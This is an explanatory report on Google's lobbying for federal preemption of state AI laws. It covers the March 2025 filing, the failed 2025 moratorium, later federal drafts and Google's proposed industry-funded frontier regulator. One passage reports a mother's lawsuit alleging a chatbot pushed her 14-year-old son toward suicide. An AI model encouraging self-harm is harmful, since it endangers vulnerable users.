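# Google's advocacy for federal preemption of state AI laws

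## What federal preemption means and what Google asked for in March 2025

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress and the fifty state legislatures can often regulate the same product, and preemption determines which rule a company must follow when their laws conflict. The doctrine shapes the rules for drugs, banking, air travel and car safety. In 2025 it became a central issue in American AI policy. The United States had no general federal statute on AI, state legislatures were writing their own AI laws, and several companies that build AI models asked the federal government for a single national rule. They wanted it to replace differing state laws that apply to the same product or company, which the industry calls a patchwork.

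Google, which develops the Gemini models, made that request in its own name in a March 2025 filing to the White House. The filing had one paragraph on the subject, and Google's description of the state laws it wanted to override changed between the summary, a section heading and that paragraph. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI regulation (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Google later proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen regulator in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*.

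### How federal law overrides state law

The authority for preemption comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The legal advocacy group A Better Balance, in *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), describes the clause as a choice-of-law provision, under which a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. The clause gives the federal government no new power to regulate, so preemption requires a valid federal law.

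*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides the doctrine into express and implied preemption. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation contains a clause that displaces state law. How much state law it displaces depends almost entirely on how Congress worded that clause and on any savings clause, which preserves certain state laws.

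When no clause in a federal statute settles whether it preempts state law, courts may infer that it does. This is called implied preemption. One form, field preemption, applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that a court finds no room left for the states to regulate. It displaces even state laws that agree with the federal scheme. The Supreme Court has applied it to nuclear safety, alien registration and locomotive equipment.

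Conflict preemption is narrower. It applies when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In the Court's usual hypothetical for the first case, federal law bans avocados with more than 7% oil and a state bans those with less than 8%, so no seller could satisfy both. As an example of the second, Adkins and colleagues cite a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business with Burma. The state shared Congress's aim, but the Court struck the law down because Congress had chosen milder, more flexible sanctions.

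Courts have sometimes presumed that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". The Supreme Court has used this presumption against preemption inconsistently, and lower courts disagree about whether it still applies to statutes with an express preemption clause.

A federal standard can also be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. It can be hard to tell which from the federal rule alone. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiff argued under state law that Honda should have fitted a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, so the Court held that the state claim would defeat their purpose, and the federal rule worked as a ceiling. Eleven years later, in *Williamson v. Mazda*,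 the Court let a similar claim about a seatbelt proceed because giving manufacturers a choice of seatbelt was not a significant federal objective.

A "national standard" for AI could be a floor or a ceiling. The Center for American Progress, for example, wants a strong federal floor, with states free to go further. A floor would raise the minimum requirements, but a company operating in every state would still have to track the states with stricter rules. A company that objects to fragmentation therefore needs a ceiling, at least on the subjects it cares about.

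A president cannot preempt state AI laws simply by issuing an executive order. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *Executive Order on AI*, an executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, and only federal law preempts. Presidents and agencies can override state law when they act under a power granted by Congress or the Constitution, as when a federal safety regulation overrides a state one. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) finds that neither has granted such a power over AI in general. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, similarly concluded that the order President Trump signed in December 2025 directed agencies to work against state AI laws but overrode none of them. Bullock also doubted that existing federal regulations would displace many of those laws. Preemption would therefore realistically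 have to come from Congress, and a company seeking it can ask the White House to support a bill.

### The state laws in view, and Google's position before 2025

Two state measures stood out by early 2025. One was California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which it identified as those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Google wrote to Wiener with concerns about the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it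 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, became law in May 2024. It applies to models of any size when they are used in "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or weigh heavily in, decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, schooling or health care. In its 2024 form, the act requires developers and the businesses that deploy these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers must assess the system's impact, tell people when it is helping to make a decision about them, and let them appeal adverse decisions. Developers must give deployers the documentation they need to do this.

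In *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported nearly 800 state AI bills in early 2025. It described companies as nervous about Colorado's law and California's pending rules on automated decisions. It also noted that some of the bills placed no duties on private companies. The total overstates what developers had to comply with, since it counts bills that had not become law.

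Google had commented on this activity in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (Walker, 2024), published on 26 June 2024 while SB 1047 was before the California legislature. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent Alphabet, endorsed five bills in Congress and praised the federal government's approach as thoughtful. He wanted regulators to focus on a system's outputs, to fill gaps in existing law instead of duplicating it, and to let each agency handle AI in its own sector with technical help from a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

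Walker discussed state bills under the last of the seven principles, "Strive for alignment". He counted more than 600 of them, called for intervention "at points of actual harm, not blanket research inhibitors", and asked for regulation to reflect "truly national approaches". He did not name SB 1047, but "blanket research inhibitors" fits that bill, which would have regulated models before anyone had used them.

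Walker's post did not use the word "preemption" or ask Congress to override state laws. States could reach a national approach by copying one another's statutes, or Congress could set a floor. By mid-2024, Google already preferred uniform rules and sector regulators, and it added the request for preemption nine months later.

### The filing of 13 March 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, and in February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to put in it. The government's archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 responses. Google's is the twelve-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Most of it concerns electricity for data centers, export controls, copyright, patents, government purchasing and foreign regulation rather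 than preemption.

The paragraph on state laws has three sentences, two on AI and one on privacy. Google asked the administration to support federal preemption, among other steps, to avoid "a fragmented regulatory environment that would slow the development of AI". It called such action "properly a federal prerogative" and linked the resulting national framework to national security and to an environment in which American innovation could thrive.

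Google stated these reasons without much argument. It gave no estimate of what differing state laws cost a developer and no example of two that conflict. Its claim of a federal prerogative is best read as a claim about which government ought to act, since no federal statute had reserved the subject and the states' ordinary powers cover public safety. Google supported the national security reason more fully elsewhere in the filing, arguing that the federal government has unique expertise in judging whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It wanted a single examiner internationally too, with other countries accepting a developer's tests with its home government so that a model could be tested once and sold everywhere.

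It is less clear what would have replaced the state laws. For frontier models, Google described largely voluntary federal measures: technical evaluations, guidelines, and security protocols that industry and government would develop together. It recommended model cards and technical reports, the documents in which developers already describe their models, and opposed mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Google did not use the words "floor" or "ceiling", but its request for a "unified national framework" only makes sense as a ceiling, because the framework would not be unified if each state could add requirements.

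In the third sentence of the paragraph, Google asked for "a national approach to privacy", saying that state-level fragmentation was creating uncertainty for companies. The sentence does not use the word preemption, but Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, read it as a request to preempt state privacy laws, which is the natural reading of a complaint about fragmentation. Privacy law matters to AI developers in particular because it affects what data they can train on. Google wanted a federal framework to treat publicly available and anonymous data differently from data that identifies a person.

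For AI applications, by contrast, Google argued that governments should regulate particular uses, because autocorrect and an emergency-room tool do not carry the same risks. It wanted governments to build on each sector's existing rules and intervene directly "only where demonstrably necessary". It also argued that responsibility should fall on whoever controls a given step, and that developers should not be held responsible for misuse by customers or end users. The technology newsletter Platformer objected to this last point in *America crafts an AI action plan*, reading it to mean that Google would escape responsibility if someone used a future Gemini model to create a pathogen.

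### Which state laws the request would override

Google described the state laws it wanted preempted in three ways. In the executive summary, it asked for federal policy to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development". In the section heading, it called for federal legislation against "a patchwork of laws at the state level, especially for frontier AI development". In the paragraph under that heading, it asked for preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models".

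The differences look larger when applied to actual statutes. Colorado's act is a useful test, as are two California statutes from later in 2025. The California statutes came months after Google's filing, so Google cannot have had their final text in mind.

California's SB 53 is a frontier transparency law and in some respects a lighter successor to SB 1047. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a transparency report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. Bullock describes it as a light-touch law requiring the kind of safety protocols that every frontier developer already publishes.

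SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. If a user could be misled into thinking the chatbot is a person, the operator must make clear that it is not. Operators must also maintain a protocol for responding to talk of suicide. For users they know are minors, they must also provide break reminders and take measures against sexually explicit material.

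| State law | Summary: laws "on frontier AI development" | Heading: a patchwork, "especially for" frontier development | Body: laws that "affect frontier AI models" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (frontier transparency) | Overridden | Overridden | Overridden |
| Colorado AI Act (algorithmic discrimination) | Survives | Overridden, on the natural reading | Possibly overridden where the system uses a frontier model |
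| SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Survives | Overridden, on the natural reading | Probably overridden where the chatbot uses a frontier model |

SB 53 would be preempted under either the summary's wording or the heading's. The summary's wording would leave the other two laws in place because neither is about developing frontier models. One governs consequential decisions, and the other governs conversations with a product. The heading is broader because it uses "especially" to mark a priority among state AI laws in general, so legislation based on it could preempt all three.

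The wording in the body is the hardest to apply because it depends on a law's effects rather than its subject. Suppose a Colorado employer screens applicants with a tool built on Gemini. The act's duties fall on the employer and the tool's vendor, but they influence how a frontier model can be used and perhaps what its developer must document. Suppose another employer uses a simple scoring formula, which involves no frontier model. Colorado's act would be preempted for the first employer but still bind the second, though both made the same kind of decision about the same kind of applicant. SB 243 would likewise be preempted only where a frontier model is involved. Its effect on the model is more direct, because an operator may have to change the model's behavior to keep certain content away from minors.

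Courts might well read "affect" narrowly. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), which Adkins and colleagues discuss, the Supreme Court held that a whistleblower's state claim was not preempted because its effect on nuclear safety decisions was not "direct and substantial". Under that test, Colorado's act would have a good chance of surviving and SB 243 a weaker one. But that case concerned implied field preemption. If Congress wrote "affect" into an express preemption clause, the statute's definitions and savings clauses would matter more than the precedent. Google proposed no definitions or savings clauses. It also didn't ask for a child safety exemption, which Bullock notes that Republican-led preemption efforts have typically included in some form.

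On balance, the narrow reading fits the filing better. Google went on to describe a framework "for frontier AI models", and the filing's separate section on applications would be odd if preemption were meant to cover every state rule on chatbots and hiring. Still, Google does not promise the states any role in that section, and a legislator who wanted a broad bill could have quoted the heading in support. In its public blog summary, Google used the narrow version, describing state-level rules "on frontier AI development", the phrase that TechTarget quoted. Axios (2025), by contrast, reported a request for preemption of "state-level AI laws", without mentioning frontier AI.

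### What other companies requested

OpenAI's request was the closest to Google's. In a filing of the same date, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, complained of 781 state bills and proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with the federal government on testing and security. Participants would gain liability protections, including preemption of state rules "that focus on frontier model security". This category is narrower than Google's, which covered laws that "affect" frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example and noted that preemption would need an act of Congress. But OpenAI wanted relief from state law in exchange for joining a purely voluntary scheme, whereas Meyer judged Google to be open to federal regulation of specific applications. Anthropic (2025) did not mention preemption or state laws. It asked for federal capacity to test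 powerful models, tighter export controls and better security at AI laboratories, and said testing should become compulsory if evidence showed critical national security risks. Microsoft's priorities, according to the summary that Axios saw, were infrastructure, skills, access to data and protection against AI fraud. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, written after the government released the comments in April, lists no preemption request from Microsoft either, though a short summary could have omitted one.

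TechNet, a trade association that lobbies for its member companies, went further on timing than any of the four. Axios reported that TechNet asked for a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development "until national standards are adopted", which would have stopped the states before a federal rule was in place. Google's filing does not request a moratorium.

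## The ten-year moratorium of 2025 and Google's part in it

In May 2025, two months after Google's filing, House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, without supplying federal rules to replace them. Congress has often overridden state law while setting a national standard, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. But it had never really overridden state law without putting something in its place, according to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an account of the campaign for the moratorium in the newsletter Obsolete.

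### From an outright ban to a condition on broadband money

The House passed its version on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that it covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". States would have been unable to enforce such laws, including existing ones, for ten years, and could not opt out. Shortly before the vote, the bill's drafters exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. States could therefore still have enforced criminal deepfake statutes, but Colorado could not have enforced the civil duties in its AI Act.

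A direct ban was unlikely to survive in the Senate. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about policy rather than the budget out of such bills. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition. His text required states to comply with the ten-year pause if they wanted a share of $500 million in new money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet access in underserved areas. The Senate parliamentarian, who applies the Byrd Rule, accepted this, to the surprise of people on both sides.

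A state could have kept its AI laws by refusing the new money, and would have lost only its part of the $500 million. If it took any of that money and then broke the condition, it could have forfeited its whole share of BEAD's $42.5 billion. An earlier draft might have let the Commerce Department impose the condition on the $42.5 billion even for states that refused the new money. Cruz's committee revised the text to rule out that reading after the parliamentarian reopened her decision.

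The choice would have been harder for some states than for others. Montana and New York were due similar total amounts of BEAD money, but it equaled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's, according to Obsolete. In many states, the governor alone could have accepted the deal and bound the state for years after leaving office. Cruz specified on 25 June that states could still pass "tech-neutral laws" that affect AI, such as general consumer protection or intellectual property statutes, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025).

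The last version was a compromise Cruz reached on 29 June with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the clause. It cut the pause to five years and kept the tie to broadband money. It also listed exemptions for laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Blackburn wanted the last exemption for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops AI tools from copying an artist's voice without consent.

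These exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A coalition of more than 130 organizations, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, argued that this condition undid the exemptions. States had written many of the laws in question to address problems that algorithms create, so those laws burden AI systems by design. A company could have challenged a state's chatbot safety law on that ground. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, raised the same problem.

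INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet and network companies, disagreed. In its *Cruz AI Framework* (2025), its chief executive, Chip Pickering, cited a memorandum from the law firm Venable to argue that "generally applicable laws", including those on likeness and child safety, would remain intact. That answers only part of the objection. A statute written specifically about chatbots or voice cloning may not count as generally applicable, so the critics had the better argument about the laws that Blackburn most wanted to protect.

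### The opposition and the 99–1 vote

State officials of both parties opposed the clause from the start. Forty attorneys general warned that it would nullify enacted and proposed state laws on AI-generated explicit material, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed it, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the governors' letter to Congress. *GOP State Leaders Urge Congress Not to Pass AI Law Moratorium* (MacKenzie, 2025) mentions another letter, from 260 state lawmakers. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) was also "strongly" opposed, Tabin (2025) told a Vermont committee in *Written Testimony on behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*.

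Child-safety campaigners objected above all to the lack of any federal replacement. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, was among the parents who appealed to Congress after their children died because of online harms. She has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote in a letter that without federal action, the moratorium would let AI companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

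The compromise lasted less than a day. Advocacy groups on the left and prominent figures on the right attacked it at once. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) reports that Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, said he had called Blackburn himself about striking the clause. On the night of 30 June, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. She said there were "problems with the language" and argued that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass laws on privacy and deepfakes while the states had succeeded. Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

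The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Cruz voted to strike his own clause. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep it, and a person with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that his vote may have been a mistake.

The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests. With Democrats united against the clause, Republicans could lose only three of their senators, and Bloomberg Government had already found at least four who had reservations. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the clause no longer had the votes to survive, and its supporters had little reason to vote for it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had campaigned against the moratorium, said that only hours earlier the clause had looked as if it might survive. Trump signed the bill without the clause on 4 July,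 and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption.

### The evidence of Google's involvement

Google said very little about the clause in its own name. Perrigo and Chow name Google and OpenAI among the companies that had earlier favored barring state AI rules, which fits the March filing. But Google's lobbying disclosures and the coverage by the Associated Press, Time, Bloomberg Government and Obsolete contain no public endorsement of the moratorium by Google. Google did not reply to Obsolete's request for comment. Executives at other companies spoke more openly. Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, warned of "50 conflicting approaches", and OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

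INCOMPAS campaigned openly for the moratorium. In a statement published on 19 May, Pickering gave the House bill his "strongest endorsement" and singled out the section that contained the moratorium (INCOMPAS, 2025). On 30 June he backed the five-year version as a "temporary pause". PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta among the members he lobbied for. Bloomberg Government found that companies had "largely deferred to trade associations" on the moratorium, and named INCOMPAS and the Chamber of Commerce.

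A member company does not necessarily share its association's position. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that TechNet spoke in favor of a pause as the Senate considered the compromise. Anthropic belongs to TechNet, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium. Google, also a member, did not distance itself from the moratorium.

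Google's donations reveal little about its view because it funded groups on both sides. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists the politically engaged groups that receive the most from its US policy team. They include the Chamber of Commerce, which organized a letter to Senate leaders supporting the ten-year ban (U.S. Chamber of Commerce 2025, published 9 June), and the R Street Institute, whose analyst Adam Thierer had proposed a "learning period moratorium" in 2024. But the list also includes the Center for Democracy and Technology, which criticized the compromise, and NCSL. INCOMPAS is not listed, but that does not contradict the reports of Google's membership, since the list covers only the largest recipients.

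The most direct claim about Google came from the Financial Times, which reported on 18 June, citing unnamed sources, that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ten-year ban. The companies did not comment. The report may describe only the INCOMPAS campaign, because Pickering is the only lobbyist PYMNTS names in its summary, and Obsolete describes the same report as being about "a lobbyist" working for the four companies. If Google's own staff or hired firms were also calling senators, the report is evidence that Google itself pressed for the clause.

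An unnamed tech lobbyist gave Obsolete a possible explanation for the companies' caution. The lobbyist said that the clause came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies all wanted blanket deregulation but avoided asking for it because they feared looking greedy. This is one anonymous person's view of several companies' motives, but it fits Google's public behavior.

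Google's federal lobbying disclosure for the second quarter of 2025 does not show whether the company lobbied on the moratorium. Companies must list the issues they lobby on, and Google's list includes the One Big Beautiful Bill Act as a budget item and, separately, "Generative AI" and "AI principles", but does not mention a moratorium, preemption or state AI laws. Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site that reprints the list, reports that Google's lobbying subsidiary disclosed $3,170,000 in spending for the quarter. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out over AI* (2025) puts Meta at $5.8 million and Amazon at $4.5 million for the same period.

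The budget entry is weak evidence that Google lobbied for the moratorium. The bill was mainly about tax and spending, and Google's list also includes the tax treatment of research costs and foreign income. The same entry appears in Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, months after the Senate removed the moratorium and the bill became law. Google could have made a more specific disclosure, as Axios found Anthropic did when it reported lobbying on "AI provisions in the reconciliation bill".

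The $3.17 million covers every issue on a list that runs from online advertising to immigration, with no breakdown by issue, so it doesn't measure what Google spent on state AI laws. It may also leave out some of Google's lobbying. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* alleges that Google moved its in-house lobbyists into the subsidiary in 2020 and then stopped counting lobbying by senior executives at the parent company.

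### How the clause differed from Google's request

In March, Google had asked for a national framework centered on frontier models. The House moratorium applied to AI in general and contained no framework. A Colorado employer who screens applicants with a simple scoring formula would still have had to follow the state's act under Google's wording, but probably not under the House text, because it also covered automated decision systems that didn't use a frontier model. Even the moratorium that TechNet proposed in March had been limited to frontier development.

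Google's March filing cannot count as an endorsement of the moratorium clause. A company can want one federal rule to replace fifty state rules without opposing all regulation, and Google had accepted some federal regulation of AI applications. The clause was also broader than Google needed if its main concern was another bill like SB 1047.

But the gap does not show that Google opposed the clause. The House version would have given it immediate relief from state frontier laws, and Google could have kept asking for a federal framework afterwards. Pickering defended the pause on these grounds, calling it "breathing room for Congress". The risk was that Congress would never write the framework, because a moratorium would have removed much of the industry's reason to ask for one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who championed the clause in the House, had said in February that "we can't preempt something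 with nothing".

Amodei made that objection publicly, calling the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and warning that without a federal plan the country would have neither state action nor a national policy. Google could have cited its own March request to say the same, and it had reason to if it cared about the framework as much as about relief from state law. Its silence could have innocent explanations, such as internal disagreement or reluctance to cross the party in power. But associations it belonged to were campaigning for the clause and Google did not publicly dissent, so it was more likely content to see the clause pass than opposed to it.

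## Federal proposals since the Senate vote and Google's 2026 plan

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, supporters of preemption looked for another bill that Congress would have to pass. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. On 18 November President Trump called for one federal standard in place of fifty state ones. The leaders never published an agreed text, so it was unclear which state laws the proposal would override and whether any federal rules would replace them.

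Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told Fox News on 30 November, while the leaders were still considering the idea, that more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures. He asked how companies could cope with such varied rules and still compete with China. Like the earlier count of nearly 800, the figure includes bills that never become law. Pichai's complaint helped the case for a national rule, but it was not an endorsement of the clause, which nobody had published. Two days later Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defense bill was not the best place for preemption, and Congress passed the bill without it.

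### The executive order and the White House framework

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so this one relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. It told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the broadband money left over after states have paid for building networks. Cruz had tried a similar funding condition in the Senate that summer.

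The main test came in Colorado, where the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over the state's AI Act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notice requirements. EPIC said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have sped up the rewrite, but Polis had already asked for changes when he signed the original act in 2024.

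On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed policy statement. In the FTC's view, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out an agency's opinion, which a court could reject, so the proposal gave companies an argument to use in litigation but did not exempt them from state law.

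The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March. The administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep general laws, such as those against fraud. It also advised Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Congress has not enacted it. Google does not appear to have taken a public position on the order or the framework, and its June white paper mentions neither.

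### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan text, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had said in 2025 that Congress could not preempt "something with nothing". The draft pairs federal duties with a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

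Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* traces most of those duties to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a frontier safety bill that was then awaiting the governor's signature. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. They would also have to hire federally licensed auditors, who would check every six months whether the developer was obeying the law and managing its risks adequately. The audits would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

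The draft would also be weaker than some state laws on incident reporting. A developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois set a 72-hour limit. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that CAISI's authority, like the preemption, would end after three years.

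Trahan's office listed state laws it expected the bill to preempt, including California's AB 2013, which makes developers post summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks. It said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general keeping a role in enforcement. But Roll Call pointed out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that SB 315 would remain in force. That is probably wrong, since both Trahan's office and the Future of Privacy Forum counted the law among those affected.

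Laws on the use or deployment of AI would stay in force, including most of a statute like SB 243, which governs how companies offer companion chatbots. A law requiring a company to change how it trained or tested a model before release would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the state was regulating a product or the development of a model. Google's 2025 phrase "affect frontier AI models" raises much the same problem.

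TechNet, a trade association to which Google belongs, welcomed the draft as a way of "avoiding a patchwork of conflicting state regulation", without endorsing particular clauses. NetChoice, an internet industry association whose members have included Google, praised the national standard but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime", which it said could expose trade secrets. Google does not appear to have commented on the draft.

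Opponents mainly objected to the loss of state power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". Two union leaders gave it a "hard no", and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". The White House was also skeptical, but because it disliked strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

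On 23 July Obernolte responded with a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among the cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors, and control of their own purchasing. SB 53 would be the main target, since it deals with two of the three restricted areas. Google does not appear to have taken a public position on this bill either.

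### How Google's frontier regulator would work

Google set out its own plan on 25 June, three weeks after the draft, in a white paper titled *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. The paper treats frontier models as a national security matter and proposes separate policies for widely deployed AI, meaning everyday applications such as chatbots. For frontier models, it recommends a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency.

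The idea has precedents in the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid under a federal energy regulator. Google says such organizations write and enforce binding rules, while a government agency holds the "ultimate veto". A private regulator may avoid the White House's objection to a new federal rulemaking body, but it could still impose the kind of requirements the White House dislikes.

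A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. The initial threshold would be 10²⁶ training operations, the number California used in SB 1047. Google considers computation a poor measure of risk because it covers some models that pose little danger and misses others that pose more. NIST or the FARO would therefore replace it with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help someone carry out a cyberattack, or give expert-level help in creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

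Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on the FARO's board, but Google does not specify the proportion of each or who would appoint them. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could oversee the FARO. Google argues that industry funding would let the FARO pay market salaries to attract people who understand the technology. Some of its staff could hold security clearances.

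Each member would publish a safety framework that sets out risk levels, the safeguards for each, and how the company protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The framework would also cover serious incidents and internal oversight. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Google also wants the FARO itself to verify safety practices before release, but does not explain whether the FARO could block a model or how it would punish a false attestation.

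Outside auditors would then check once a year whether the company had followed its framework. These audits would be "procedural", so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The auditors would work from a standard set of documents, and the company could address their findings before the final report went to the FARO in confidence. In the longer term, once the FARO had adopted technical standards, companies "could be required" to have their models audited against them.

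Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the audits as "voluntary". The white paper never uses that word, but one passage supports the description, saying that laboratories "could" hire auditors while they wait for national benchmarks. Elsewhere, Google wants the FARO to ensure that companies are "engaging with annual governance process audits", which would be difficult if companies could refuse. The two passages are consistent only if the audits start as voluntary and become compulsory later. Google sets no date for that change, so a legislator turning the plan into a bill would have to choose one.

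The plan is noticeably gentler than the draft that Obernolte and Trahan had just released:

| | Google's FARO plan | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Industry-funded body under a federal agency | CAISI, a government body |
| Frequency of audits | Once a year | Every six months |
| Subject of audits | At first, whether a company followed its own framework | Compliance with the law and adequacy of risk management |
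| Recipient of audit reports | The FARO, in confidence | CAISI |
| Penalties | None specified | Up to $1 million a day |
| State laws | No preemption clause proposed | Three-year bar on laws specifically regulating model development |

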